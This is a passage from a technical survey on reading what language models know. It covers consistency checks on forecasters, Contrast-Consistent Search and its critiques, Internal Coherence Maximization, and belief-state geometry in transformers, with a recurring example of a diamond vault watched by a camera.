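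Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers could calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The table shows the correlation between the betting measure and the Brier score for five of the checks and for all ten combined. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

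| Check | What consistency requires | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for A in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
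| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, while the negation check gave opposite results on the two. This may be partly because a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

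Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for all ten checks. The sample of forecasters was also small. Consistency may therefore help rank forecasters before the outcomes are known, but it is weak evidence that any particular forecast is right.

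### Removing the contradictions

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, removing a forecaster's contradictions might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this by treating a model's forecasts as prices and replacing them with the consistent prices that a bettor would move them to. For example, if a model gives a 0.6 probability that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the forecasts become about 0.55 and 0.45. With GPT-4o mini, this improved consistency on the checks they corrected for, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

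The correction reduces the total squared error by only 0.005, whether or not A happens. If A happens, the original forecasts have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.25, for a total of 0.41. The corrected forecasts have errors of about 0.2025 each, for a total of 0.405. If A doesn't happen, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.605. The gain is small because splitting the difference adds no information about A. The correction can even make the forecast someone asked for worse, as when A happens and its forecast has dropped from 0.6 to 0.55.

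Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a better way to use contradictions between forecasts. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The forecaster answered each question separately, and its answers often contradicted each other. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts, given all the related questions together and the forecaster's reasoning on each.

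| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of order (such as a higher probability for 5% than for 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +3.98% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.57% | −53.45% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.32% | −82.52% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction gained little accuracy or lost some. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.32% to 2.67%. This makes sense because a contradiction doesn't show which forecast is wrong, and the evidence behind the forecasts helps to decide which one to change. The trained model also learned from outside information, because its training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

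### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model trained to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception even if its internal states contain the correct answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the answer from those states without using labels that showed which answers were correct. They reasoned that truth follows logical rules that few other features of a model's states are likely to follow.

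Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal states. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, one pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its internal state at the end of each.
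3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe might only detect which word came last.
4. Train the probe to turn each state into a probability that the text is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Let p₊ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ its probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over the questions:

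consistency loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

Both losses are necessary. With the consistency loss alone, the probe could output 0.5 for every input, and with the confidence loss alone, it could output 0 for every input.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
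| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ and compares the result with 0.5. But the last two rows have the same loss, so training can't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. They also describe a way that could, in principle, identify the correct reading without labels, using statements joined with "and".

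"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, excluding one model whose training had included most of these questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the models' internal states contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS missed.

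Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could recover correct answers when the model's outputs were wrong.

### Any yes-or-no property will do

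Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses don't single out truth. Choose any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now take a probe with

p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h.

The probe's consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because h is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is 0. The average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is h, so the probe answers "yes" exactly when the question has the chosen property. The proof does not depend on whether "yes" is the right answer.

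For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are hens mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe outputs "yes". "Are sheep mammals?" has 15, so it outputs "no". The probe is wrong both times, but its loss is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the proof to probes that aren't perfectly consistent or confident. Flipping a probe's answer wherever it differs from a chosen property makes the probe match that property. Each flip replaces both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it is lower when a probability is near 0, but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues considered this an unintended bias and corrected it by squaring the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋. With this correction, the flipped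 probe has the same loss as the original.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's state, and probably no such sum tracks whether a question has an even number of letters. Truth might still be the property that CCS usually finds, but the reason would then be how the model arranges its states, not the two losses.

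### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds when another property stands out. They used three language models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most, and k-means sorts the states into two clusters.

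In the first experiment, the methods had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each review. The methods had done well on the original texts, but with Chinchilla their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. PCA and k-means had learned to detect the added word. Many of the CCS probes had too, with 100% accuracy, but others had not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

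A more realistic version inserted someone's opinion into the text, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, a single mention did not produce this pattern, but repeating her opinion several times did. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected Alice's opinion, or only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

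The probe can also classify by Alice's opinion when the text doesn't state that opinion. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for texts about companies, although they classified other topics well. PCA and k-means were less affected.

Two further results suggest that the logical rules contributed little to the methods' success. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt said to interpret the questions literally, which shouldn't matter to a probe that detects truth. PCA also agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Scott Emmons had already noticed in 2023 that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the results of Burns and colleagues.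 Writing each question with both answers seems to account for most of the success. After the effect of the final word is removed, truth is often the biggest remaining difference between the two texts, but CCS only assumes this, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

A probe trained on the correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the states still contained the answer about the film review, but nothing in CCS favored it.

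### Consistent fictions

An older, philosophical form of the objection is that fiction can be coherent too. A careful novelist can describe a town without contradiction, but the town still doesn't exist. Adding more rules of logic doesn't help, because the novel can obey those as well.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have a version of this problem. Much internet text expresses what particular people believe, so a model that predicts it well is likely to represent the beliefs of political groups, religions and famous people. These beliefs can satisfy many of the same rules as the model's own knowledge. Collin Burns had suggested there would be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because language models can represent very many features and other people's beliefs are useful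 for predicting text.

In the vault example, a probe might find the beliefs of a guard who watches only the screen, instead of the facts. Those beliefs are as consistent on the night a picture in front of the camera fools the guard as on any other night, so the probe would pass every test of logical consistency.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for more than logical consistency. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples as true or false and then asks how well a language model can predict each label from all the others. For a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

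U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum measures mutual predictability. To calculate P, the algorithm puts the other labelled examples into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives to the remaining label. I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term favours labels that follow a pattern the model can pick up. If the model gives each of four labels probability 0.9 after seeing the others, the logarithms add up to −0.42. If each gets 0.3, they add up to −4.82. But labelling every example "true" is also a simple pattern, so Wen and colleagues added the second term to exclude it. If the task is to compare two answers, for instance, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

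The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so ICM can't try them all. It searches instead:

1. Give a few randomly chosen examples, usually eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
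5. If the total score has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
6. Lower T and go back to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls towards 0.01. The search therefore accepts many changes for the worse at first, which helps it escape bad early labels, and hardly any later. It needed only about two to four rounds per example on average.

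The repair step was important because a search that relied on the score alone left many contradictions in place. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, and at this setting the score barely penalizes a contradiction. Each contradictory pair counts twice in I and so lowers the score by 2 points, but raising the probability of a single label by about 4% offsets that.

### What the labels achieved

Wen and colleagues then trained the language model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new examples from three tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions about common misconceptions, and in Alpaca, it decides which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and one with 70 billion for the others.

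| Source of the labels | GSM8K-verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or the benchmark | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe, for comparison | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

For the first two tasks, the top row comes from the benchmark's own correct answers, and ICM nearly matched them. For Alpaca, the top row comes from a single human judgement per example, and ICM did better, measured against the majority opinion of four people.

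Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The five people Wen and colleagues hired gave perfectly consistent answers but were right only 60% of the time on the test set. A model trained on ICM's labels reached 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% from training on the correct labels.

In a much larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train a model that scores answers, then used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

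They also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not link a poem's quality to mentions of the sun. So ICM can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler methods on the same tasks to find out which parts of ICM its results depend on. They scored each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of the untrained model without examples and 100% is its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples in the prompt.

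Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples still clarify the task and the answer format. A better method asks the model for labels, removes the contradictions, puts the labels in a new prompt and asks again. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Training the model on such labels instead of putting them in the prompt closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

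None of these simple methods optimises mutual predictability directly, although repeated prompting probably increases it. Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. When they removed logical consistency, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, ICM almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original comparison. The prompts ended in an extra space, which may have lowered the untrained model's accuracy and made the gap look larger. When they ran the published code with the same settings, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would have required correct labels.

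The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw. The consistency rule required two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels matched, so the supposedly unsupervised method received information from the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule requires all four to be labeled true or all four false, so if the model confidently labels Rome false, the other three must also be labeled false, which is correct. This weakens what would have been the most relevant of the three tests, since TruthfulQA is about widespread false beliefs.

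The simple methods also fell behind training on correct labels when more data was available. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while training on the model's own labels mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new. A model's own labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

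### Moral judgements

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions, where the correct label is less clear. They used four language models and 2,024 judgements sampled from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral opinions on matters such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For every model, ICM's labels matched Norm Bank's at least 81% of the time, more often than the answers the same model or its chatbot version gave when asked directly.

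ICM's results varied a lot across the moral frameworks in the ETHICS benchmark. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism, where the model compares how pleasant two situations are. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people.

They conclude that language models have moral reasoning abilities that ICM can bring out. A more cautious reading is that ICM can recover widely shared opinions. Norm Bank's creators presented it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong, so the 81% measures agreement with those participants. If most of them were wrong about something, a model would score higher by agreeing with them.

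A third test, which counts an error when a model denies that some group has a human right, has a similar difficulty. ICM reduced the error rate to 4.1%, from 11.97% for the original models and 9.85% for the chatbots. But all the models made far fewer errors when the statement was that people should have the right, rather than that they do, so some of the errors may have been accurate descriptions of places where people lack the right in practice.

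### Why these methods often work

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a perfectly consistent set of answers may follow any property. In practice, however, ICM and simpler alternatives often find the right answers. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that these methods start with a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which supplies the information that labels would otherwise provide.

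Qiu and colleagues measure the coherence of a set of answers by multiplying the model's probability for the first answer by its probability for the second given the first, and so on through the set, then taking the logarithm of the product. This standard is stricter than the absence of contradictions. The more coherent a set is, the fewer bits it takes to write down in a code based on the model's probabilities.

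Suppose there are 2,000 questions and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones. The correct set takes 2,000 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 304 bits, to encode. Labels that follow the number of letters would take about 2,000 bits if the model couldn't work out the rule and gave each label a probability of 0.5. Both sets may be free of contradictions, but the correct one takes far fewer bits because of the model's training. A method can use this difference to avoid most of the arbitrary properties in the theorem.

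ICM's score differs from this product because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. It can therefore reward labels for supporting each other in a circle. Suppose two statements are each equally likely to be true or false, but have a 0.99 probability of sharing the same label. Labelling both "true" has a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. ICM instead multiplies 0.99 × 0.99 to get about 0.98, because each label is almost certain given the other. Labelling both "false" would score just as high. Qiu and colleagues point out that philosophers have had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for revising one's principles and judgements until they fit together. Some philosophers worry that it is circular to let beliefs support each other.

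Qiu and colleagues prove that methods that prefer short descriptions get the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy when they measure length with the model closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available in practice. The theorem applies when there are some correct labels and many unlabelled questions. For the case with no labels, they offer only a conjecture.

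Their explanation also implies that a method based on coherence can fail, because it will prefer whatever is easier for the model to continue, and a common misconception or a well-known ideology can be as easy to continue as the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to bring out knowledge that people lack, because consistent and prominent human beliefs may be wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested lost accuracy when another feature was more prominent than truth.

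The vault is a hard case for the same reason. Suppose the predictor can also answer questions in words, and the owner uses ICM to label the statement "the diamond is in the vault" for thousands of nights. Labels that follow the diamond and labels that follow the camera image are both free of contradictions, so ICM would select whichever set is easier for the model to predict. That may well be the set that follows the image, because training scored the predictor only on camera images.

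## Internal states as summaries of the predicted future

Consistency tests compare a model's answers with one another. Another line of research starts from the data and works out what any good predictor of those data must track, so researchers know what to look for in the model's internal states.

The main idea is that a predictor can forget any difference between two histories that makes no difference to the future. If Monday's footage and Tuesday's footage give the same probabilities for everything the camera might show from then on, the predictor can treat them as the same. If the probabilities differ at any later point, an ideal predictor has to keep the two apart. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, turns this into a definition. Histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if

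P(f | h) = P(f | h′) for every possible future f.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts how researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, also came to define a state by what it predicts, though by a different route.

### Updating a belief state

Suppose the pedestal in the vault is either occupied or empty. Its state stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.9. Each hour a sensor reports "occupied" or "empty", and the report is correct with probability 0.8. An ideal predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the pedestal is occupied, and the first report is "occupied".

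1. The report raises the probability to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. An hour passes, and the pedestal may have changed. The probability falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The predictor gives a second "occupied" report a probability of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The probability of 0.74 is the predictor's belief state, meaning the probabilities over hidden conditions that it holds after the observations so far. After two reports there are four possible histories:

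| Reports | Belief an hour later | Probability that the next report is "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied, occupied | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| Empty, occupied | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| Occupied, empty | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| Empty, empty | 0.165 | 0.299 |

The two middle histories contain the same reports in a different order, and the later report affects the prediction more. A predictor that only counted the reports would therefore lose accuracy. But a predictor doesn't need to store the whole list, because this one number contains everything in a year of reports that helps predict the future.

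With more hidden conditions, the belief state is a list of probabilities, η. Each possible observation x has its own table of numbers, T⁽ˣ⁾, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a system in condition i produces x and moves to condition j. After observing x, the predictor's new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the vault, one such update takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.74.

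Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next observation but different ones for later observations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 01, the next digit is the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the digit after it must be 0. If the first two are 10, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after it has only a one in four chance of being 0. A predictor that treated these two histories as the same would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less well.

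### The shape of belief in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network contains belief states. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and trained them only to predict the next symbol. The networks were tiny, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, to which each layer adds its results.

The first process, Mess3, resembles the pedestal with a third option. It has three hidden conditions and three letters. The paper's probabilities imply that the hidden condition persists with probability 0.9 and that each letter matches the condition the process has just moved to with probability 0.85. Belief states over three conditions can be drawn as points in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points reachable by repeated updating form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. This gave the researchers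 an intricate prediction to test.

For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief state b and recorded the network's activations a. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. Three controls addressed the worry that a regression on 64 numbers might draw almost any shape:

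- They repeated the fit at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with a similar error.
- They shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Its belief states and next-letter probabilities are linearly equivalent, so any network whose activations contain the right next-letter probabilities will also yield the fractal. The second process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit, so the next-bit probabilities don't determine the belief state. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between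 belief states in the network with the correct distances and found an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) When they used distances between next-bit predictions instead, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore distinguished histories that give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones, although it was trained only to predict the next bit.

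For this second process, the regression recovered the whole belief state only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues expected something like this, since the last layer needs only the information relevant to the next bit. They also note that someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing belief states linearly, so the finding depends on what training tends to produce. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the architecture affects the result and finds that attention, which lets a transformer use earlier symbols, modifies the ideal updates.

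Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states are present but not that the network uses them to predict.

### Larger models and more natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether six open language models represent belief states and whether they use them. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one of 40 processes with known hidden conditions. Nobody had trained the models on such processes, and the researchers designed 30 of them for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the correct belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process.

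The researchers then altered the part of the activations that the probe reads. Two kinds of targeted replacement left the predictions about as good, but inserting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. So the models' predictions depend on that part of the activations.

The outputs of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only as accurate as a rule based on the last three to five letters, which a model could follow without any belief state. But Balcells and colleagues found that the activations usually contained better information than the outputs reflected. They also trained probes to read the belief states of one process from activations produced by a related process, and this worked better than the similarity of the two processes could explain. Some of what a probe reads is therefore common to a family of processes, so a high R² alone doesn't show that the model has identified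 the right one.

If an internal state summarises the future, correcting it should also improve later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that predict video-game images and feed their own predictions back in. In one game, replacing a model's activations at one step with those computed from the real image raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction.

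To calculate the correct belief states and compare them with a model's activations, researchers need to know the process that generated the text. No such process is known for real text, and Jerpelea (2026) points out in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* that if researchers could write one down, they would not need language models. Jerpelea therefore added one known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while an outside program pushed its activations in one of eight directions at every word or word fragment. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew both the writing model and the rules of the ring.

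| | R² with the ideal observer's beliefs | Active direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |
| Model trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Control model trained on text with random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |

The control model had learned how each direction affects the text, but not how the variable moves around the ring, and it did nearly as well. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 or so from carrying a belief forward by the right rules. The two models were indistinguishable before the first change of direction, as expected, since knowing how the variable moves doesn't help there.

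It is still unknown whether language models hold belief states about the hidden variables of real language, such as the kind of discourse a text belongs to. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, but warns that features that are active together can form such a shape just by covering different parts of a shared variable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved belief structures, but only in numerical settings. Shai and colleagues expect that belief states for language, or even for a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store them only in compressed form. It isn't known which distinctions the compression would lose.

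### Same state, same continuations

The theory describes an ideal predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how a trained model will generalise to sequences held out of its training. Another group of researchers has tested this by comparing how a model continues different histories.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds with a finite number of states, where each move leads to exactly one next state. They first show that a model can nearly always predict a legal next move without knowing anything about the state. In one example, two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.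 Two positions can differ in every column and still allow the same next moves, because the difference only affects which longer sequences of moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one history but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

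They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

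| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe reads the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Differences between states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The models almost never predicted an illegal turn, and the first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same place, the models often allowed different continuations after them. A probe can therefore find the right state in a model whose predictions don't consistently reflect it.

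Some of the low scores in the last column are expected, because the training data for a model trained on shortest routes contains no legal turns that lead out of the way. Nothing in that training would push the model to give those turns a probability above 1%. This doesn't explain the first model's score on the same-state test. The shortest route onward from an intersection depends only on the intersection and the destination, so an ideal predictor of shortest routes would ignore how the taxi got there.

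Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their procedure added a street only when no real street could account for a turn. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have had to pass above other streets. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model had not simply learned the right map and made occasional errors.

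The errors mattered when routes included detours, which the researchers simulated by replacing some turns with other legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the first model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with 75% replaced. In the vault, 10,000 quiet nights are a narrow sample, as the shortest routes are, and a night with a thief falls outside that sample as a detour does.

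Language models given short seating puzzles showed the same mismatch. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but scored only 0.21 on the same-state test.

### Planetary orbits

The taxi models were tested on variations of their training task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a trained model a new task with little data, to find out what the model relies on. Its example is the step from Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions, to Newton, who found the law of gravitation behind their orbits.

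Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 100 small artificial datasets. In each, the correct output was a simple function of the Newtonian state, which is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that organised orbits by this state should extrapolate similarly for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

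In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor even for our own solar system. The researchers then used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of simulated galaxies. The program found a different law for each sample, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

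The theory of predictive states suggests a partial defence of the model. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its exact mass, so two histories that differ only in that mass have almost the same future. Distinguishing them would barely improve predictions of position, so an ideal predictor might not do so, and it would then lack the mass it needs to calculate the force. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five laws also leave out the distance, which the recorded positions determine.

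Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello suggests what such models rely on instead. They fine-tuned models trained on game records to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. In statistical tests, several kinds of network also tended to group together positions with the same legal moves. The small transformers of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, kept apart histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. One plausible reason is that a network can easily represent a process with 36 belief states, whereas Othello has far too many positions, and a distinction that matters only many moves later does little to improve the prediction score.

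### Worlds that give the same observations

Even a perfect predictor that passed all these tests would leave the vault's owner with a problem. Suppose the pedestal may hold the diamond, a glass copy or nothing, and the sensor can't tell the diamond from the copy. From one hour to the next, whichever object is there stays in place with probability 0.9. When an empty pedestal is filled, the new object is the diamond 60% of the time and the copy 40% of the time. The starting probabilities are 0.3 for the diamond, 0.2 for the copy and 0.5 for an empty pedestal.

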